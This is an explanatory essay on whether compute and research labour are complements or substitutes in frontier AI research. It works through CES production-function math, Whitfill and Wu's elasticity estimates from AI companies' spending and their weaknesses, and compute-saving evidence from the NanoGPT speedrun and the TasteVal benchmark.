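# Whether compute and cognitive labour are complements in frontier AI research

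## What does it mean for compute and research labour to be complements?

AI research has two main inputs, cognitive labour and computing power, or compute. Cognitive labour is the thinking that goes into choosing, designing, coding and interpreting experiments, whether people or AI systems do it. Researchers need compute because they mostly test an idea by training a model that uses it and measuring the result.

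For most of the field's history, people did all the thinking. AI systems now do a growing share, which raises the question of how much faster research would go if thinking became abundant and compute did not. If neither input is worth much without the other, progress runs into a compute bottleneck, where extra thinking adds little because the available compute can't run experiments fast enough. If thinking can substitute for experiments, AI might improve its own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of hardware, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. Economists treat this as a question of whether compute and research labour are complements or substitutes. Both terms have more than one technical meaning, and the difference matters for what follows.

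### One idea, from proposal to final run

Most companies say little about how they develop their models. An exception is *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), in which Hugging Face, a publisher of open AI models, describes how it developed SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers).

For example, such a team might have to decide whether to use a method that reduces the memory a language model needs for long texts. The model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed, and this store shrinks if groups of attention heads, the components that retrieve information from earlier in the text, share their entries. A researcher can calculate the saving on paper. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 and a text of 8,192 tokens (word fragments), the store takes about 4 gigabytes without sharing and 1 gigabyte if every four heads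 share. But someone has to train the model to find out how much worse sharing makes it at answering questions.

Researchers first try an idea in a small test. Hugging Face's standard small test trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took about a day and a half on eight Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 300 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). People choose a single setting to change and select benchmarks that can show a difference this early in training. The chips do the arithmetic, and people then judge whether a gap between two curves is real or noise. If the idea passes, a larger test can follow. For its larger tests, Hugging Face trained the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. The final run trained on 11 trillion tokens and occupied 384 GPUs for 30 days. It used 276,480 GPU-hours, about 900 times as many as the small test.

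The team ran over a hundred of these tests. Together with debugging and a restart of the final run, they used 161,280 GPU-hours, more than half as much as the final run. Much of the human contribution was deciding which tests to skip. Hugging Face warns that a flawless test of an unimportant choice wastes as much compute as a sloppy test of an important one. Researchers call this skill research taste, which means choosing the right experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.

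### Three uses for the same chips

The two rounds of tests used *research compute*, the computing power for experiments (sometimes called experimental compute). The final run used *training compute*. Running the finished model takes *inference compute*, whether the user is a customer or the company's own research staff.

The final training run can be a small part of what the largest companies spend on compute for research and development. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on this compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to scaling experiments, basic research, generating synthetic training data and other development work, so some of it is research compute only in a loose sense.

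AI researchers run on inference compute, so a company's cognitive labour depends partly on its chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) model cognitive labour as the sum of a company's human staff and its AI copies. If an AI system can fully replace a human researcher and one copy takes c units of compute to run, a company with inference compute K_inf and algorithms of quality A can run A × K_inf / c copies. Better algorithms therefore allow more copies on the same chips. A company with a fixed number of chips must divide them between running AI researchers and running experiments, a trade-off that did not exist when all researchers were human.

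Writers use "compute" to mean different things, which can mislead readers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote an OpenAI statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI's "research compute" evidently includes running AI coding agents, which Cunningham and colleagues count separately from experiments in their own model. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses "compute" to mean only inference compute, and points out that the resulting model therefore cannot show whether a shortage of experiments would prevent an intelligence explosion. So a claim that compute will or won't hold research back is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of compute its author means.

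### The production function

A production function gives the output for every combination of inputs. For AI research, the inputs here are research compute, K, and cognitive labour, L, and the output is the pace at which AI software improves. The *marginal product* of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other input unchanged.

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how readily one input replaces the other. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company would raise its ratio of compute to labour if the price of labour relative to compute rose by 1%. If wages rose by 10% relative to the price of compute, the company would use about 21% more compute per researcher with σ at 2, but only about 5% more with σ at 0.5, because it would have few ways of doing the same research with a different mix. Economists call two inputs *gross substitutes* if σ is above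 1 and *gross complements* if σ is below 1.

Most of the literature on this question uses one particular formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

F = (γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

F is effective research effort, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. Doubling both inputs doubles F. When σ equals 1, ρ is zero and the formula is undefined, but its limit is the Cobb-Douglas function, F = K^γ × L^(1−γ), in which every 1% of extra labour adds (1−γ)% to effort no matter how much labour there already is. As σ falls towards 0, F approaches the smaller of K and L. In that limit, each researcher needs a set amount of compute, and any surplus of either input goes unused. When σ is infinite, F is a weighted sum of K and L.

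Research teams working in parallel partly repeat each other's work, so doubling research effort, F, may less than double the pace of progress. A common way to model this is to make the pace proportional to F^λ, with λ above 0 and at most 1. A λ of 1 means no work is duplicated, while at 0.5 doubling the effort raises the pace by only 41%. Whitfill and Wu call λ a parallelization penalty, while Tadepalli uses the older name, the "stepping-on-toes" parameter. Their equations also include a term for ideas becoming harder (or easier) to find as software improves, but it doesn't affect how compute and labour combine at a given moment.

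The CES formula is popular largely because it is convenient, and there are reasons to be cautious about it. Cunningham and colleagues say the function's shape is not obvious because it depends on the returns to intelligence and on how AI systems differ from people, and nobody understands either well. Representing research labour as a single number, L, is also crude. Tadepalli notes that it implies some number of first-year computer science students must do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and this is hard to believe. The formula is more reliable for changes in the number of researchers than for changes in their ability.

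A value of σ also applies only to a particular pair of inputs. Tadepalli's model uses a σ of 0.61, but this describes how well one research task replaces another when AI can do some tasks and people must do the rest, not how well thinking can replace experiments.

### Two meanings of "complement"

In *Elasticities of Substitution and Complementarity*, Stern (2008) sorted ten elasticities from seventy-five years of literature and concluded that "there is no one true elasticity of substitution". For AI research, two of the meanings in use need to be kept separate.

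Inputs are *q-complements* if more of one raises the marginal product of the other. This is close to the everyday meaning of "complements": with more GPUs, an extra hour of a researcher's time yields more. Inputs are *gross complements* if σ is below 1. This condition is much stronger, and it is the only one of the two that caps what labour can do with fixed compute.

In the everyday sense, compute and labour are complements if more of one raises the marginal product of the other. This condition is weak. Stern explains that when there are only two inputs, they either meet it, which makes them q-complements, or cannot replace each other at all, apart from some odd cases. In a CES function with equal weights, equal starting amounts of compute and labour, and λ = 1, a tenfold increase in compute raises the marginal product of labour 3.4-fold if σ is 0.83. The marginal product still rises 1.8-fold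 if σ is 2.58, even though the inputs are then gross substitutes and labour could in principle drive progress without limit.

Duplicated effort complicates this slightly. Write the pace of progress as Y = F^λ, and write F_K and F_L for the marginal products of compute and labour in F. The marginal product of labour in Y is then

∂Y/∂L = λ F^(λ−1) F_L

To see what extra compute does to it, differentiate again with respect to K:

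∂²Y/∂K∂L = λ F^(λ−1) F_KL − λ(1−λ) F^(λ−2) F_K F_L

F_KL is the effect of extra compute on labour's marginal product in F, and for a CES function it equals F_K F_L / (σF). Substituting this in gives

∂²Y/∂K∂L = λ F^(λ−2) F_K F_L × [1/σ − (1−λ)]

Everything in front of the square bracket is positive, so compute and labour are q-complements exactly when 1/σ exceeds 1−λ. Broer (2004), in *The Elasticities of Complementarity and Substitution*, uses different symbols to reach an equivalent condition in a worked example about firms.

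The two terms in the bracket work in opposite directions. Extra compute makes an hour of thinking more useful, but it also raises total effort, which makes the next hour more likely to repeat something another team has already done. For gross complements the first effect is always larger, because 1/σ is above 1. For gross substitutes, which effect is larger depends on λ. If σ is 2.58, 1/σ is 0.39, so the first effect is larger only when λ is above 0.61. At a λ of 0.8, compute and labour are both q-complements and gross substitutes. At a λ of 0.5 they are neither kind of complement, and a tenfold increase in compute lowers the marginal product of labour by about 16%.

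Hugging Face recommends a small team with plenty of compute, and says two or three people would probably be enough to do the main training of a model like Llama 3. That is good evidence that researchers get more done with more chips, but it doesn't show whether σ is above or below 1. It therefore doesn't settle whether a company with a fixed number of chips and an enormous supply of AI researchers would reach a limit on how fast it could make progress.

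### Ten times the labour, the same compute

In a simple example, compute and labour have equal weight (γ = 0.5) and λ is 1. Both start at one unit, so effort is 1. Labour then rises to ten units while compute stays at one.

When σ is 0.83, ρ is −0.2. Multiplying labour by ten with compute fixed makes the labour term 10 to the power −0.2, or 0.631, and leaves the compute term at 1. Their average is 0.815, and raising that to the power 1/ρ, or −5, gives about 2.8, so ten times the labour brings about 2.8 times the progress. The table shows the same calculation for other values of σ and larger increases in labour.

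| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 6.0 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 32 | 330 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 24 | 1,000 | 320,000 |
| No limit | 1 | 32 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

The value 2.58 is the higher of two estimates that Whitfill and Wu drew from AI companies' spending. The value 0.83 comes from Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which uses it to illustrate how a ceiling arises.

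The formula gives a ceiling because, when ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. That leaves (γK^ρ)^(1/ρ), which equals γ^(1/ρ) × K. With γ at 0.5, K at 1 and ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 to the power −5, or 32. Software could therefore improve up to 32 times as fast as before, but this calculation sets no limit on how good it eventually gets.

A tenfold increase in labour speeds up research 2.8-fold if σ is 0.83 and 3.2-fold if σ is 1, a difference that would be very hard to detect in real data about research progress. However, only the lower value implies a ceiling on the speed-up. Reaching even half of that ceiling, a 16-fold speed-up, takes roughly 14,000 times the original labour. So when compute and labour are gross complements but σ is close to 1, the gains from adding labour level off very gradually.

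The height of the ceiling is very sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. With equal weights, it is only 2 if σ is 0.5, but 1,024 if σ is 0.91. The weight on compute matters about as much. With σ at 0.83, changing γ from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the ceiling from 32 to about 6, while changing it to 0.3 raises the ceiling to about 410. Duplicated effort also limits how much progress can speed up. With λ at 0.5, a 32-fold increase in effort speeds up progress by a factor of only 5.7. Because the ceiling is proportional to K, doubling research compute doubles the effort that unlimited labour could achieve. Informed people disagree about whether AI research has a ceiling low enough to matter.

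### What thinking can save

The case for a high σ starts with the compute that researchers could save through better judgement. Hugging Face used 115,200 GPU-hours on its tests, not counting the debugging and the restart. A team with a better sense of which changes would matter might have reached the same design with half as many, in which case better judgement would have replaced 57,600 GPU-hours. Forethought lists other ways to save compute: run experiments at a smaller scale, design them better, stop them early when the answer is clear, come up with better ideas, and make every part of the software more efficient. Many economic estimates of σ come from manufacturing, which offers far fewer opportunities of this kind because a washing machine factory, for example, can't learn what it needs to know by building a tiny washing machine.

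The case for a low σ is that machine learning is an experimental science. Whitfill and Wu summarise the sceptics' view as being that ideas eventually have to go through experiments that use a lot of compute. For example, Hugging Face found that training on scientific papers from arXiv can make small models worse, even though the papers look like ideal training text, dense with expert knowledge. One can explain this afterwards (the papers are specialised and their style is narrow), but the team concluded that "reasoning alone isn't enough". Sceptics add that better experimental design can save only so much compute. Once every experiment is as efficient as it can be, further progress takes more experiments, and the number needed grows as the easy ideas get used up.

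Both cases have strange implications at the extremes. When σ is above 1, neither input is essential. With equal weights and σ at 2.58, a laboratory with one unit of labour and no computers would still make about a third as much progress as one with a unit of each, which is implausible for modern AI research. When σ is below 1, research cannot proceed without compute, but Forethought points out that thinking could in principle replace experiments completely, because an unlimited number of AI researchers could do the arithmetic of a training run in their heads. Forethought treats this as a toy example that would never be feasible. It would not save chips either, since the AI researchers themselves run on chips and would do the arithmetic far less efficiently than an ordinary training run.

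σ may vary with the ratio of labour to compute. Thinking could replace compute easily while there are careless experiments to cut, but much less easily once only the necessary ones remain. In that case, a company could see large gains from its first tenfold increase in AI labour and small ones from the next, and an elasticity measured during the first increase would overstate the gains from the second. The CES formula cannot capture this because it holds σ constant.

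## What do AI companies' spending choices show about substitution?

Every AI company divides its research budget between people and chips. If it tries to get the most research for its money, the way this split changes with prices reveals σ, the elasticity of substitution. The cost of a calculation has fallen sharply relative to researchers' pay since 2014, so a company that could easily replace thinking with experiments should have shifted its budget heavily towards compute. Less is known about what companies did, because they publish little about their spending and most of the good figures are recent.

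### Where the money goes

Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on compute for research and development (R&D) when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used details of the companies' models to estimate the cost of their final training runs. These runs came to 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The equivalent figure for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6%, although OpenAI spent over twenty times as much as either company.

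These percentages are rough. Denain and Wu had to assume what fraction of their peak speed the chips reached (15% to 35% in the main phase of training) and what an hour of chip time cost ($1.50 to $3.00). About 40% of MiniMax's total comes from one model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. As at OpenAI, not all of the remainder is research compute. Still, the estimates would have to be very wrong for final runs to make up most of the total at any of the three companies.

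These companies also spend far more on compute than on people. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of that year. The staff figures cover all employees, not only researchers. Press reports imply that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.9 billion on staff and all other non-compute costs in 2025.

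In all of 2023, Anthropic paid $433 million for compute and infrastructure. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it paid almost $10 billion, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). Most of the $8.9 billion it spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to R&D, and less than a third went to serving customers, as Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

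In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures, one of which was for AI companies to report regularly how they allocate compute. The company argued that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That figure is useful for judging a company's priorities, but estimating σ requires many years of data on how compute is split between experiments and final runs.

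Estimating σ, the elasticity of substitution, takes many years of spending data because a single year's budget can't separate σ from γ, the weight on compute in the CES production function. Compute might take three quarters of the money because γ is large, whatever the value of σ. Only the way spending responds to a change in prices can distinguish the two.

### From a budget to an elasticity

Whitfill and Wu made the only published estimate of σ that uses AI companies' own spending. Suppose a company wants a certain amount of research effort, F, at the lowest cost. It pays w for a year of an employee's work and r for a unit of compute, and chooses its staff, H, and its research compute, K, to minimise wH + rK. (H stands for human labour. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no cognitive labour before 2025.)

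At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on staff adds as much effort as the last dollar spent on compute. Otherwise the company could move a dollar from one to the other and gain. With F_H and F_K for the marginal products of staff and compute, this means that

F_H / F_K = w / r

For a CES function, the left-hand side equals ((1−γ)/γ) × (K/H)^(1/σ). Substituting that in, raising both sides to the power σ and taking logarithms gives

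ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + σ ln(γ/(1−γ))

The last term is constant, so the equation is a straight line with slope σ. A researcher with data on staff, research compute, wages and compute prices can estimate σ by regression. Duplicated effort and the growing difficulty of finding ideas don't affect the equation, because they change how much research effort achieves, not the cheapest mix of staff and compute for a given amount of effort.

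The same equation shows what happens to the budget. Multiplying K/H by r/w gives the compute bill as a multiple of the wage bill:

rK/(wH) = (γ/(1−γ))^σ × (w/r)^(σ−1)

Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 2.58, a company would use about 380 times as much compute per employee, and its compute bill would grow 38-fold relative to its wage bill. If σ is 0.5, it would use about three times as much compute per employee, and its compute bill would shrink to about a third of its former size relative to its wage bill. The ratio of the two bills stays the same only if σ is 1. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula with σ equal to 1, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The formula gives compute a weight of 0.45, which implies that compute always takes 45% of a cost-minimising research budget.

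There is a problem with measuring compute in raw calculations. A laboratory learned more from testing an idea on a 1-billion-parameter model in 2019, when OpenAI's best model had 1.5 billion parameters, than it would today. If researchers need tests that keep up with the size of the best models, then a fixed amount of compute buys less and less useful evidence. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version of the model, in which the input is not compute but the number of near-frontier experiments that a company can afford:

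E = x × K / K_tra

K_tra is the compute used to train the company's frontier models. The factor x accounts for tests run at less than full scale. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from tests at a thousandth of full scale, x is 1,000. Whether they can is a large question, but the answer doesn't affect the estimate of σ as long as x stays constant.

A near-frontier experiment costs r × K_tra / x. Putting E in place of K, and this price in place of r, and then rearranging gives

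ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + (1−σ) ln K_tra + constant

So the frontier-experiments version has the same form as the raw-compute version, with training compute as an extra variable.

### Four companies and 27 data points

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. Each observation is one company in one year. The regressions use 27 observations, although the stated date ranges add up to only 25.

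Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, which doesn't separate researchers from sales or operations staff. Training compute comes from Epoch AI's database of notable models, added up over all the models a company trained in a year. If a company released no major model that year, Whitfill and Wu used the previous year's figure. They calculated the price of compute by dividing the rental price of the chips each company was probably using by the number of calculations those chips can do. Wages come from published accounts where these exist (DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018). For the other observations, roughly half of the total, they estimated wages from job advertisements, visa records and salary websites, and assumed that salary makes up 40% of total pay.

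Each regression gives every company its own baseline, so the estimates depend on how each company changed over time, not on differences between companies. The table shows the main estimates and the checks, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data or method | Observations | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
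| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute price calculated differently | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

With raw compute, σ is 2.58, so compute and labour are strong substitutes. With near-frontier experiments, σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments grew too. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for errors in the underlying data, the standard errors rose to 0.66 and 0.42. Even then, both main estimates are more than two standard errors from 1, one above and one below, so random noise is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

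The checks are less reassuring than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They say that in every case they tried, the inputs were substitutes in the raw-compute version and complements in the frontier-experiments version. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the raw-compute σ fell to 0.89, and a value below 1 means complements. This estimate is close enough to 1 to be compatible with either substitutes or complements, and with equal weights it would let research effort grow to more than 300 times its starting level before reaching a ceiling. Still, pricing chips differently was enough to remove the evidence for strong substitution. The estimate for 2020 onwards, 1.49, is also within one standard error of 1.

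### The same prices, opposite answers

The two versions disagree because compute became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose, for example, that the price of compute falls to a tenth, wages stay the same, staff numbers grow tenfold, and both research compute and the size of a frontier training run grow a thousandfold.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Annual wage | 1 | 1 |
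| Employees | 1 | 10 |
| Price of a unit of compute | 1 | 0.1 |
| Research compute | 1 | 1,000 |
| Price of a near-frontier experiment | 1 | 100 |
| Number of near-frontier experiments | 1 | 1 |

When compute is measured in raw terms, the relative price of labour rose tenfold and compute per employee rose 100-fold. The slope is ln 100 / ln 10, so σ is 2. When it is measured in experiments, labour became 100 times cheaper relative to an experiment, and experiments per employee fell to a tenth. The slope is then ln 0.1 / ln 0.01, so σ is 0.5.

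In both calculations, the company's compute bill grew tenfold relative to its wage bill. If compute is the input, the company spent a larger share on it as it got cheaper, which is what happens with substitutes. But experiments were getting more expensive, so if they are the input, the same rise in spending share is what happens with complements. Both descriptions fit the same budget, so we can't tell from the data which is right.

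Whitfill and Wu offer one statistical reason to doubt the raw-compute version. If that version were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimate of σ, yet the estimate drops from 2.58 to about zero. This argument is weak because they did not measure research compute and training compute separately.

### Research compute as a third of training compute

No company publishes yearly figures for its research compute. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company in every year, and they call the result the coarsest of their variables.

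By contrast, the later figures from Denain and Wu (Wu also co-wrote the elasticity paper) imply that other R&D compute cost about nine times as much as final runs at OpenAI, seven times as much at Z.ai and more than three times as much at MiniMax. Part of the gap comes from how training is defined. OpenAI's reported training bill for 2024 was $3 billion, enough to train dozens of models the size of GPT-4, so much of it probably went to experiments. Another part comes from measuring compute in dollars instead of calculations, since chips are idle more often between experiments than during a final run. But chips would have to do nearly thirty times less work per dollar in experiments than in final runs to bring OpenAI's ratio down from nine to a third.

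After Whitfill and Wu posted an early version of the paper online, a reader noticed that their figures put OpenAI's research compute at only about $30 million, when the company had spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. Whitfill and Wu replied that the slope of the line stays correct as long as the error is unrelated to relative prices, so an error in the ratio that is the same everywhere would do no harm. They agreed, though, that the discrepancy should make people less confident in the result.

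That condition is hard to accept. The price of compute fell throughout the period, so any steady change in the ratio of research to training compute would be related to it. The ratio may well have changed. A company that is catching up can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many experiments, as Denain and Wu point out, and it loses this advantage as it approaches the frontier. (Their own figures give this only mixed support, because Z.ai's ratio is close to OpenAI's.)

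In the example above, the estimates of σ depend heavily on the ratio. If research compute had grown 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold, with everything else the same, the compute bill and the wage bill would have grown equally and both versions would give a σ of 1. If it had grown 10,000-fold, the raw-compute σ would be 3 and the frontier-experiments σ would be 0.

The assumption has an even stranger effect on the frontier-experiments regression. With K equal to K_tra/3, the quantity on the left-hand side becomes

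ln(K/H) = ln K_tra − ln H − ln 3

Training compute is now on both sides of the regression. The regression can match the ln K_tra on the left perfectly with the ln K_tra on the right, which leaves only headcount to explain. What the regression then estimates is

ln H = −σ ln(w/r) + σ ln K_tra + constant

Research compute drops out of the calculation, so the reported σ depends only on how headcount moved with relative prices at a given level of training compute. An estimate of −0.10 means that for every 1% rise in wages relative to compute prices, these companies had about 0.1% more staff than their training compute alone would predict. Many things could explain that, such as investors' enthusiasm or the launch of a product that needed a sales team. The estimate can't show how many experiments a researcher needs, because the number of near-frontier experiments is assumed to be the same in every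 year of the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that they are in effect holding that input constant, and that the frontier-experiments estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot.

The rewritten equation also contains σ twice, so if the model is right, the response of headcount to training compute should give the same value of σ as its response to prices. Whitfill and Wu report only the value from prices. Staff numbers grew over the decade but training compute grew far faster, so the value from training compute would probably be above zero and well below 1. Labour and experiments would still be complements, but this result would depend on the same assumption.

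Having training compute on both sides also explains why the frontier-experiments regression accounts for 98% of the variation in its data, so that close fit isn't evidence in its favour. It also undermines the statistical argument against the raw-compute version, because adding training compute would change the estimate if training compute moved with relative prices at all, even if the raw-compute version was correct.

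The raw-compute regression measures how fast total training compute per employee grew as chips became cheaper. It doesn't have training compute on both sides, but it also has no independent data on research compute. Companies scaled up training for many reasons besides chip prices, including the discovery that larger models reliably perform better and the investment that followed. The regression treats all of that growth as a response to prices, which probably raises its estimate of σ.

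### Trends, wages and missing quality

Even with better data on research compute, two problems would remain. First, chips got cheaper almost every year between 2014 and 2024, while training runs and companies got bigger. The regression has a baseline for each company but none for each year, so it would show a strong relationship between almost any two quantities that rose steadily over the decade. Second, the standard errors treat each company as a single cluster of related observations, and this method is unreliable with only four companies.

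Prices and quantities may also share a cause. If researchers become better at using large amounts of compute, companies will pay them more and also give them more chips. Wages and compute per employee will then rise together, which will look like substitution in the regression. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for this by using the general level of skilled wages near each company as an instrument, meaning a variable that affects the price of researchers but has no other effect on how much compute each one uses. The results hardly changed (2.77 and 0.13). But local wages probably followed the same upward trend as everything else, and in the frontier-experiments regression they predict relative prices only weakly, just below the strength economists usually look for.

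The wage data are poor but probably matter less. For example, OpenAI's figures switch from published accounts to estimates after 2018, and any mismatch between the two would look like a change in pay. However, estimates of σ for DeepMind alone, which has the best wage data, are close to the main ones. Using total headcount is more worrying for companies that hired many non-research staff as they launched products. If researchers made up a smaller share of employees by 2024, compute per researcher rose faster than measured, and the true raw-compute σ would be higher.

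Readers of the early version also questioned whether companies choose the cheapest mix at all. One guessed that doubling the number of researchers at Anthropic would multiply its research output by 1.5, while doubling its GPUs would multiply it by only 1.18. If σ is 1, the company should then spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on compute. The reader put the actual ratio at about 0.28, roughly a ninth of that. Whitfill and Wu replied that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, a ratio of 0.7, which is closer to 2.5 but still well below it. They agreed that the true price of each input may differ from the wage and the rental price, because hiring very quickly is costly and bulk buyers get discounts on chips. If these hidden costs changed over the decade, the estimate of σ is biased.

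Another objection was that better algorithms make experiments cheaper, as well as making AI systems cheaper to run. Whitfill and Wu accepted that their raw-compute version had therefore understated how quickly compute was getting cheaper. If algorithms in the example above also became ten times more efficient, effective compute per employee would rise 1,000-fold and its relative price would fall 100-fold, so σ would be 1.5 instead of 2. The correction moves the estimate towards 1 but not below it. It doesn't change the frontier-experiments version, where better algorithms improve the experiment and the frontier run equally. The exception is if the company stops scaling up and uses the savings to run more experiments at the old level of capability.

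The objection that matters most for automation is that faster or more capable researchers might make up for missing experiments even if adding ordinary researchers can't. Companies can't hire someone who thinks ten times as fast as the best human researcher, so we can't infer from their past spending what such a researcher would be worth. Whitfill and Wu agreed with this. At best, their method measures what additional ordinary researchers can replace.

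### Compute's share of the budget

Greenblatt argued more simply, without a regression, that if compute and labour were strong complements, compute's share of research spending should have fallen as chips got cheaper. A bakery that needs one oven per baker spends a smaller share of its budget on ovens when ovens get cheaper. At AI companies, compute's share did not fall. At MiniMax and Z.ai, R&D compute costs at least two and a half times as much as the whole staff. Anthropic's annualised compute bill is now about ninety times its 2023 level, so its payroll would have had to grow ninetyfold to keep pace, although this bill includes the compute used to serve customers.

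Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, answered that near-frontier experiments have become more expensive. If researchers need those experiments, compute's share of spending should rise under strong complementarity. In the bakery example, the price of an oven of a given size has fallen, but each baker now needs a far bigger one.

Davidson's answer shows that a rising compute share is compatible with strong complementarity, but it doesn't show that researchers need bigger experiments, which would have to be established separately. The price of a near-frontier experiment also differs from an ordinary market price because companies set it themselves when they decide how large to make their next model. They might have chosen larger models partly because chips were cheap, or because larger models sold well, and the research budget would then have grown for reasons that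 have little to do with σ. A reader of the early version added that research compute per employee had not risen much since 2018 in Whitfill and Wu's data, which makes the shift towards compute weaker evidence for complementarity than it first appears.

Greenblatt's argument is still good against the simplest form of the bottleneck claim, in which each researcher needs a fixed amount of raw compute, but it is much weaker against the claim that each researcher needs a fixed number of near-frontier experiments. If chips kept getting cheaper while the largest training runs stayed the same size, near-frontier experiments would get cheaper too, and both claims would imply that compute's share of research spending should fall. If that share still rose, strong complementarity of either kind would be hard to defend.

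## How much can better or more researchers achieve with fixed compute?

Experiments can test how much more a company would achieve with the same chips if its researchers were exceptionally good, which data on past spending can't show. Experimenters fix the compute, let different people or AI systems decide how to use it, and compare the results. In 2026, one such experiment found that the best AI model used compute more than twice as efficiently as human experts. Another, published the same month, found that AI was far from being able to do AI research alone.

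### Where the savings come from

Many good examples of thinking that saves compute come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants train a 124-million-parameter model on eight H100 chips until it reaches a set score at predicting unseen web text, and they may change almost anything else about the training. Between May 2024 and March 2026, they cut the time from 45 minutes to about 86 seconds. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied the contest in July 2026 and interviewed two prolific contributors.

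Faster code and better training methods save compute most directly. A speedrun originally used 6 GPU-hours and now uses about 0.2, so researchers testing ideas at this scale can run about thirty experiments with the compute that one used to take. METR estimated that contestants put in roughly 1,650 hours of work, worth about $250,000 at $150 an hour. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, each run now costs about $15 less, so the work would pay for itself after some 17,000 runs. A large company that spends $1 billion a year on research compute would recover such costs much sooner, because a 1% saving is worth $10 million.

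Researchers can also choose better experiments. Before forming a hypothesis, one contributor looked through the trained model's weights and its behaviour on test data for anything odd, such as a weight that had gone to zero. One record, which cut training time by 0.7%, took this contributor about 20 hours of exploring, mostly of ideas that failed, and then three to five hours of tuning on a chip.

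Researchers can save compute by running smaller experiments. Speedrun contestants mostly try ideas on a single chip and use all eight only for the final tests. This only helps if the small-scale results hold at full scale, which is much harder to achieve when the full-scale run is a frontier model.

Stopping bad runs early can save a lot of compute too. A researcher who stops half of all runs a quarter of the way through uses 37.5% less compute. It can be hard to know which runs to stop, since some good ideas give poor results at first.

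Finally, researchers can learn more from each result. Someone who repeats the starting configuration a few times knows how much scores vary by chance, so they won't spend a week building on a gain that was just noise.

These savings multiply. A team that needs half as many experiments, and half as much compute for each, needs a quarter of the compute in total.

### Forty GPU-hours each

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently people and AI models use compute on eight AI research problems. The person or model being tested describes an experiment in words. A separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 and reports the results. The person or model then designs the next experiment, and this continues until the H100 has been in use for 40 hours or 120 hours have passed. Because everyone uses the same coding agent, differences in programming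 skill should matter little. The setup is meant to isolate the part of research taste that involves designing and interpreting experiments.

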